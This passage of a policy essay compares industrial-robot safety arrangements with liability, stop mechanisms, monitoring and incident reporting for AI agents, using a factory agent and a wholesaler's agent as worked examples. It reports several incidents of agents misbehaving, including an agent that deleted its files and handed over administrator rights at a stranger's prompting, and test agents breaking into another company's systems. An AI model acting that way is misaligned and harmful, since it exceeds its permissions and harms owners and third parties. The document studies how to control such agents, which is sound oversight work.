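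This approach burdens the victim, who may have to investigate five companies while each blames the others. The mock jurors also found it hard to assign percentages of fault. They gave a party with clearly more responsibility than another at least as much blame in 84 per cent of comparisons. But when two parties had the same kind of responsibility, their shares were within ten percentage points of each other only 37 per cent of the time. Precise shares may therefore depend heavily on who is deciding.

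A law could spare the victim that uncertainty by letting the victim collect everything from the deployer. The deployer could then recover part of it from the developer, the builder or a tool supplier, according to how much control each had. This would leave the hard questions to the companies, which are better able than the victim to argue about them. It would be fair to the deployer only if its suppliers had to share their records and could not cap their contribution at a few thousand dollars.

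## Which robot arrangements carry over to AI agents?

Most robot safety arrangements assume a machine with a known job in a known place. Some AI agents fit that description much better than others. An agent in a factory might tell a robot arm which castings to pick up and in what order. A parts wholesaler's agent might read suppliers' emails, order stock and pay invoices without physically moving anything.

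### Is an AI agent like a machine?

*Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) treats the deaths of Robert Williams and Kenji Urada as the start of a history that continues with AI. European legislators borrowed from machinery law when they wrote the EU AI Act. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) describes the Act as a product safety law at its core, although its later-drafted rules for general-purpose models depart from that design. It adds that the Act gives individuals no right of redress because its institutions concentrate on products in the market.

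In *Expert opinion*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Edwards (2022) criticised the draft Act on the ground that "AI is not a dishwasher". A dishwasher's manufacturer knows best how to make it safe, but how other companies adapt an AI system may matter as much as how the developer built it. This is a good argument against treating AI like a household appliance. It is a weaker argument against comparing AI with robots, because most of the dangers of a bare robot arm depend on what the integrator and the employer do with it.

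Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* rejects the comparison more completely. Leicht argues that fault can't be divided between user and developer in the usual way, because an agent may act for many users at once, or on instructions so vague that it is hardly anyone's tool. Leicht would rather regulate AI's inputs, such as the companies, data and computing power, than its effects. But somebody still decides which accounts an agent can use, so there is at least one company to hold responsible.

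Other comparisons leave machinery out. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, by the European think tank CFG, covers nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. Nuclear plants, medicines and airliners need official approval before use, whereas integrators normally check robot cells themselves, just as most companies that deploy agents check their own agents. The closest published comparison is Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), which examines who may stop an escalator, a chemical plant, a railway and an AI agent, and on what evidence.

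The table shows what each robot arrangement depended on and whether the two agents meet that condition.

| Arrangement | What it depended on | Factory agent | Wholesaler's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named integrator | One company finishes the cell before use | Carries over | Carries over if the law names a default |
| Risk assessment of the application | Known tasks in a known place | Carries over for a fixed list of tasks | Only if its access is narrow |
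| Information for use | Facts that suppliers can measure | Mostly carries over | Partly, and it needs constant updating |
| Acceptance tests and later checks | A cell that changes only when someone on site changes it | Carries over for physical limits | Carries over for permissions, less for behaviour |
| New duties after modification | Visible changes by a company able to assess them | Carries over | Partly |
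| Lockout by the worker at risk | A worker who is present and can cut the power | Carries over | Not for customers, who are elsewhere |
| Foreseeable misuse | Predictable human shortcuts | Carries over | Carries over for types of misuse |
| No-fault compensation and suits against suppliers | Employers that insure a defined group | Carries over for employees | At most for limited losses |
| Public accident investigation | Compulsory reports and surviving evidence | Carries over with software records | Only with new reporting duties |

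### A named integrator

One company usually decides the layout of a robot cell and finishes it before production starts, so it makes sense to put that company in charge of safety. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 and finds that the new edition defines the boundaries between manufacturer, integrator and user more clearly. The factory agent fits this scheme because someone has to connect it to the robot's controller, and doing so changes the application.

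The wholesaler's agent may never be finished, because people can keep adding to it. The builder supplies the email connection, a clerk links the agent to the ordering platform in March, and a manager adds a ready-made skill from an online marketplace in June. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that nobody manufactures such a combination, and that skills that each pass a safety review can still break the rules when combined. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, describe real AI supply chains as networks, while the Act is written for a fairly straight line from model to system to deployer. The project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell AI services.

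An old die-casting line with a used robot in it had no single manufacturer, so standards and law made whoever put the parts together responsible for the whole. Because deployers give agents access to their own accounts, a similar rule could make the deployer an agent's integrator unless another company accepts the role in writing. Meyers and colleagues agree that giving one company primary responsibility can be useful before a system goes on sale, but they object to rigid roles afterwards. At that stage, they want every company in the chain to share what the others need to resolve an incident.

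Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would place most of the responsibility downstream. Under his "downstream principle", whoever receives something chooses whether to act on it. The agent's integrator is therefore responsible for acting on the model's reply, the owner for the agent as a whole, and the user for choosing to rely on the service. The principle suits a robot integrator, which can measure an arm's stopping time and send the arm back. It suits the wholesaler less well, because the company can't refuse a bad answer it doesn't recognise.

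### Assessing the application

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, applies the robot rule directly. Tests of a learned controller or a safety filter provide evidence about that component, but assessors have to judge whether the integrated system meets a standard under its operating conditions. An integrator can make that assessment for the factory agent if the employer restricts the agent to certain castings and movements.

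A general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks. Edwards gives the example of a facial recognition system that could control entry to a prison or pick out customers for advertising, and concludes that nobody can assess its risk in the abstract. The same is true of a bare robot arm, so her example supports the robot standards' approach of assessing each application. That approach is harder to apply to an agent whose user can give it a different job every day.

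Software hazards also have no fence around them, but their reach is limited. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) starts from ISO 12100, the general machinery safety standard. In that standard, a hazard becomes a hazardous situation when someone is exposed to it, and harm may follow. The paper defines people as exposed if spatial, temporal or causal conditions put them within the hazard's influence. This definition was written for robots but also works for the wholesaler. A customer is exposed if the agent can change her delivery address, wherever she lives.

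The assessor can therefore list what the agent can reach instead of everything someone might ask it to do. For each account, the list would show whether the agent can read, change, delete, send or pay, how much damage a wrong action could cause, and whether anyone could reverse it. This is manageable only if the agent's access is narrow, because some dangers arise only when tools are combined, and ten tools form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

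Reed and colleagues conclude that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions is not enough, and that the deployer has to use technical limits to restrict what the agent can do. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists several such limits, including passwords and keys that open only certain tools, spending caps, and human approval for irreversible actions. It also warns that stricter limits block some harmless work.

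Leicht raises a different objection, that rules aimed at particular harms don't account for benefits elsewhere. A model that makes a good tutor may also help a criminal, and it is hard to remove one ability without the other. This is a serious problem for rules about the model itself, but it matters less for rules about a single installation. Just as an integrator cannot excuse a crushed hand by pointing to higher output, a wholesaler should not be able to excuse a customer's lost money by pointing to faster invoicing.

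### Information for use

The standard lists the facts a robot integrator most needs, and all of them can be measured. An arm carrying a given load at a given speed takes about the same time to stop in any factory. An agent's error rate varies much more because it depends on the task, the instructions and the data, so the rate in the builder's tests may be a poor predictor of the rate in the wholesaler's office.

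Agent suppliers also publish little about safety. Perez cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, a review of 30 deployed agents. The developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results, and 135 of the index's 240 safety entries had no public information. Large customers may learn more in private, but a small wholesaler probably does not.

A buyer could require the information by contract, but would need to know what to ask for. According to Reed and colleagues, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms that outsource work to ensure that their service providers disclose developments that could materially affect that work, cooperate with the regulator, and allow access to data and premises. The rule applies to the financial firm, but it led suppliers to offer contract terms designed for the sector. Employers use the same method when they write R15.06 into an integrator's contract.

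Most wholesalers have no regulator to strengthen their bargaining position. A standard list of contents for an agent's handbook, like the one for a robot's, would help them. It could cover the tasks the builder tested, known failures, the actions the agent can take without approval, and the changes each supplier can make remotely.

A robot handbook normally arrives once, but important information about an agent may emerge a year after delivery, when it fails at another customer. Meyers and colleagues found in 2025 that the AI Act did not require developers of general-purpose models outside its systemic-risk category to exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that used those models. An agent's information for use therefore has to be updated after delivery, and someone at the deployer has to be responsible for reading the updates.

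### Acceptance tests and later changes

*Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on AI systems with physical bodies, notes that repeatable, exhaustive tests are difficult when a system works in changing real-world conditions. The factory integrator can avoid much of this problem by testing the independent safety system that limits the robot arm, whatever the agent commands.

The wholesaler can test limits too. A tester, using a copy of the database, tells the agent to delete a customer, exceed its payment limit and email a price list to a stranger. The accounts should block every attempt, whatever method the agent uses. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents with physical bodies, suggests further checks. It measures whether a system can recover from problems, leaves a record that others can audit, accepts human override and stays safe after upgrades.

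After handover, a robot cell usually stays the same until someone on site changes it, but an agent can change when the developer replaces the model, when its memory grows, or when outsiders send it new text. In *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), Reed and colleagues use "runtime behavioural drift" to mean a gradual shift in an agent's behaviour as its interactions accumulate.

Developers have far more control over a product in use than robot makers do. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. No robot maker could switch off its robots in every factory this way. The same control lets a developer correct a fault for all its customers at once, which is an advantage over robots. But it also creates a problem for the wholesaler, whose agent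 can stop or change without anyone in the company touching it.

A checksum would detect some changes. The deployer could calculate it from the agent's instructions, tools, permissions and model version, then recalculate it every night to see whether it had changed. This works only if the developer gives each version of the model a fixed name. Like a robot's checksum, it would not show whether a change was dangerous, and it would miss drift that occurred without a change in the settings.

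Monitoring the agent's actions can catch some of the rest. Perez cites a study in which a monitor detected 94.7 per cent of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance. If an agent takes five steps a second, that leaves about three quarters of a second, which would be enough time for software to block the next step but too little for a person to do so.

### When a change moves the duties

Under European machinery law, whoever substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part affected. This rule works best when the modification is visible, like a second opening in a fence, and the company making the change can assess the result.

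Edwards doubted that deployers of AI would meet either condition. A company that buys a system off the shelf will often not think it has modified anything, and it may lack the data, skills or legal rights to test or alter the system. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) adds a more basic objection, that machinery and product liability law presume a clear chain of control from manufacturer to product, and that this chain breaks when a system adapts and learns. If the wholesaler's agent gradually treats invoices differently because of what it has stored in memory, no company has modified it.

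The Machinery Regulation's four questions can still help when applied to what the agent can do. If the wholesaler turns on a calendar connection that the builder documented, the duties stay where they were because the builder planned for the change. If the wholesaler lets the agent edit customer records, which the builder's instructions rule out, that creates a new hazard and calls for a new safeguard, such as approval of each batch of edits. The wholesaler should then take on the integrator's duties for that access.

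A developer that changes the model should be responsible for the effects. Gradual drift in an agent's behavior is more like wear on a robot's brake. The deployer is best placed to notice the drift, if the builder has supplied a way to inspect and reset the agent's memory.

An employer with an old robot cell might take on these duties without noticing. Software can also stop a company from doing the same with an AI agent, because a builder can design the permissions page so that nobody can widen the agent's access without first answering the four questions.

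### Lockout and the power to stop

A technician who locks a robot's power disconnect in the off position decides when the robot can start again. This arrangement carries over to the factory agent, as long as the agent has no other way to restore the power.

The wholesaler's customers have no lock they can use to stop the agent. They are elsewhere and may learn of a wrong delivery address only when a parcel fails to arrive. The clerk can stop the agent but does not lose the money.

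The technical side of lockout carries over better. Telling an agent to stop is more like pressing a push button than locking out the power, because the model may continue anyway. Perez explains that a model can only output a request for an action, which an ordinary program with access to the account then carries out. Revoking the program's access stops the action whatever the model outputs. However, the developer, the deployer and the operator of the computing infrastructure can each stop only part of an agentic system.

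Not everyone should be able to stop the agent, either. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights because a stranger had copied the owner's display name. An oil refinery is a better model for the wholesaler than an escalator, which anyone can stop. After a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery, California required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. The wholesaler could let customers freeze changes to their own records and have a trained employee decide whether to stop the whole agent.

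Perez also used two language models to classify reports from a public database of AI incidents. They classified about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents retained for analysis as having no stop. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the usual reason was a lack of legal authority in cases of informational, economic or social harm, and a lack of technical means in cases involving physical harm or agents. The database is not a random sample, so the 80 per cent figure may not hold for harmful AI in general. The wholesaler should probably prepare for both gaps, because its system is an agent and the harm it causes is financial.

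Stopping an agent can also leave work half done, as with a robot interrupted while pouring a liquid. If the wholesaler's agent has paid an invoice but not yet marked it as paid, whoever restarts the agent may cause a second payment. Perez compares stopping an agent to shutting down a chemical plant, which operators must do in a set order, and notes that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent.

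Software has some good remedies for this. A database can group related changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* also recommends trial runs, working in stages, and compensating actions, such as a refund that reverses a wrong payment. These remedies can't undo every action, such as sending an email that someone has already read.

### An illustration: 450 altered records

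The numbers in this example are invented. The wholesaler's agent misreads an email and starts replacing correct delivery addresses in the customer database with wrong ones, at a rate of 5 records a second. An employee notices after 60 seconds and takes another 30 seconds to revoke the agent's access.

altered records = rate × (time to notice + time to revoke access)

5 × (60 + 30) = 450

As in the light-curtain calculation, the result depends on a speed and the time needed to stop, and different companies control the numbers.

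| Number | Who sets it | A possible improvement | Records altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 records a second | Builder, through default settings; database supplier, through any speed limit; deployer, through its own settings | Limit edits to 1 a second | 1 × 90 = 90 |
| 60 seconds to notice | Deployer, by deciding who watches; builder, by supplying alerts | An automatic alert after 10 seconds | 5 × 40 = 200 |
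| 30 seconds to revoke access | Deployer, by training and authorising staff; database supplier, through how quickly the change takes effect | Revocation in 5 seconds | 5 × 65 = 325 |

The model's developer does not directly set any of these numbers. Better training would make the misreading less likely, and that may matter more than any of the three improvements. But it would not limit the damage once the agent had started.

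Zhang and Xu would also require an agent to comply with rate limits to be certified. Gill-Lakhowal recommends recording how quickly a withdrawal of permission reaches the part of the robot that moves. The wholesaler could measure the equivalent by revoking the agent's access during a test and counting the edits that still get through.

The time it takes someone to notice a problem is the least dependable number. Perez recounts that in February 2026, riders at a Massachusetts station passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button beside them. He died ten days later. A wrong address in a database is much harder to see than a trapped man. If the agent ran unnoticed for eight hours overnight, it could alter 144,000 records (5 per second × 28,800 seconds).

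A cap limits an agent's edits even when no one notices a problem. If the database blocks further edits after 100 until a person approves them, the agent can alter at most 100 records before someone has a chance to look, even overnight. The cap fails if the person approves the next batch without checking.

A backup can reverse the 450 wrong address changes, but it does not prevent them. Restoring last night's copy would also erase the day's genuine orders, so a log of each record's previous value is better. If staff had already sent parcels to 2 per cent of the wrong addresses, 9 customers would still have to wait for their goods.

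The comparison with stopping distance has several limits. An integrator can measure how long an arm takes to stop, but nobody can put a reliable upper limit on how long a person takes to notice a wrong address. A light curtain in the right place prevents the injury, whereas this formula only gives a count of the damage. That count is a poor measure of harm because one wrong bank account number could cost more than 449 wrong addresses. Finally, a stopped arm poses no danger elsewhere, but another program may have copied the wrong addresses before the employee acted.

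A delay can restore part of the parallel. Suppose every edit waits in a queue for two minutes before it takes effect, and the agent cannot alter the queue. The employee needs 90 seconds to notice the error and revoke access, which leaves 30 seconds to cancel the edits before the first one reaches the live database. The delay serves the same purpose as the distance between a light curtain and the machine it guards. It slows the wholesaler's work, just as a larger safety distance takes up factory floor, and it fails if the employee takes longer than the wholesaler assumed.

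### Foreseeable misuse

Robot suppliers can anticipate many human shortcuts, such as climbing a low wall, as the judge in *Holbrook* found. AI errors seem harder to foresee. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the AI is explainable or transparent.

A builder can more convincingly claim that a particular error was unforeseeable than that a type of error was. Nobody could have predicted which address the wholesaler's agent would change first, but a builder should expect an agent that edits addresses to get some wrong. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes a widely used catalogue of software risks, lists "excessive agency" as a risk, meaning more permission or autonomy than a task requires. A builder that gives every agent administrator rights would struggle to argue that nobody could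 have foreseen the danger.

Hu and colleagues propose judging each company by what a reasonably informed company in its role should have anticipated, so that no company could escape responsibility by failing to document or test. Michigan applied a similar standard when it considered what a press manufacturer knew or should have known.

Often, though, nobody has misused the agent. A clerk who asks it to "tidy up the supplier list" has made an ordinary request, even if the agent deletes half the list. The agent's supplier should not be able to call this misuse just because its terms prohibit vague instructions. Approving 200 invoices without reading them, or giving the agent a manager's password to save time, is closer to taping over a gate switch. A builder can plan for both, for example by showing only unusual payments for approval and refusing to accept personal passwords.

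### Compensation without fault

Workers' compensation depends on a bargain within a defined group, an employer and its workers. An employee injured by the factory agent's robot already has this protection, and may still be able to sue the suppliers, including the software company.

Neither the wholesaler's customers nor a stranger who receives a leaked file belongs to such a group. They have made no bargain, and would lose by giving up their right to sue. Their losses are often purely financial and can vary widely. The same late delivery might cost one customer $50 and another a major contract. Exclusivity would also protect the deployer, the company that decides what the agent can reach.

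A narrower scheme might still work. Deployers could pay into a fund that, up to a limit, refunds wrong payments and covers the cost of restoring records, without requiring proof of fault. To use invented numbers, suppose 10,000 deployers each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a $20,000 loss. The expected annual cost is 0.01 × $20,000 = $200 per deployer, or $2 million for all of them.

But agents can fail together, while robot injuries usually happen one at a time. Reed and colleagues quote a warning from a review for Britain's financial regulator that a change to a shared model can affect many firms at once. If one faulty update caused a $20,000 loss at every deployer, the fund would owe $200 million, a hundred times its annual income. It would need large reserves, or a developer or government able to cover the shortfall.

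Leicht reports Dean Ball's broader objection to strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took reasonable care. Ball argues that companies cannot predict in detail what an advanced system will do, so the threat of such liability could stop them from deploying it. A limit on each claim would partly answer this objection, since a company can plan for a known maximum more easily than for an open-ended lawsuit. Victims would still need the right to sue for losses above the limit, and would have to find out which company to blame.

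### Public accident investigation

Schneier and Ottenheimer argue that accidents are preventable when people discuss them openly and experts examine them. They consider aviation the best model for AI, because investigators study every airline crash closely. Robot investigations have been less thorough and often do not record who integrated the cell. But employers have to report serious injuries, the machine is usually still there afterwards, and public investigators have no product to defend.

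An injury involving the factory agent would normally trigger the same process. The investigators would also need to know which version of the model was running and what instructions and permissions it had. Gill-Lakhowal recommends recording what authority a robot had throughout each action, since a physically safe action can still be unauthorised.

A wrong payment leaves no accident scene, and the victim may not know that an agent was involved. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A small wholesaler might never have learned that agents were responsible.

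*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) calls for standardised incident reports and guidelines for analysing failures. Meyers and colleagues propose a system for sharing information about incidents across industries, with standard forms and protection for trade secrets. Agents make too many small mistakes for investigators to study each one, so a reporting duty would need a threshold. American employers, for example, must report amputations but not bruises. The threshold for agents could be an irreversible loss above a set amount, or any action against an outsider's systems.

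Good records would also help to divide responsibility. Hu and colleagues suggest measuring a company's contribution as a difference between two probabilities:

contribution = probability of the harm as events happened − probability of the harm without that company's relevant decisions

A company's share of responsibility would then depend on how much it contributed to the harm and whether it could reasonably have foreseen it. Any share that cannot be assigned to a company would fall on institutions, such as standards bodies or regulators, that could have prevented or compensated for the harm but did not.

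Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe these contributions directly. Investigators would have to estimate them from logs, or by replaying the events with one decision changed. Even perfect estimates might not settle who should pay. In the earlier example of the false £9,500 invoice, a different choice by the developer, the builder or the bank would have prevented the payment, so each company's contribution is 1 − 0 = 1. If all three could have foreseen the fraud and no share falls on an institution, each is one-third responsible, even if one could have prevented it for £100 and another only for £1 million. Under Calabresi's approach, the company that could have prevented it for £100 would pay, so investigators should also record what each precaution would have cost.
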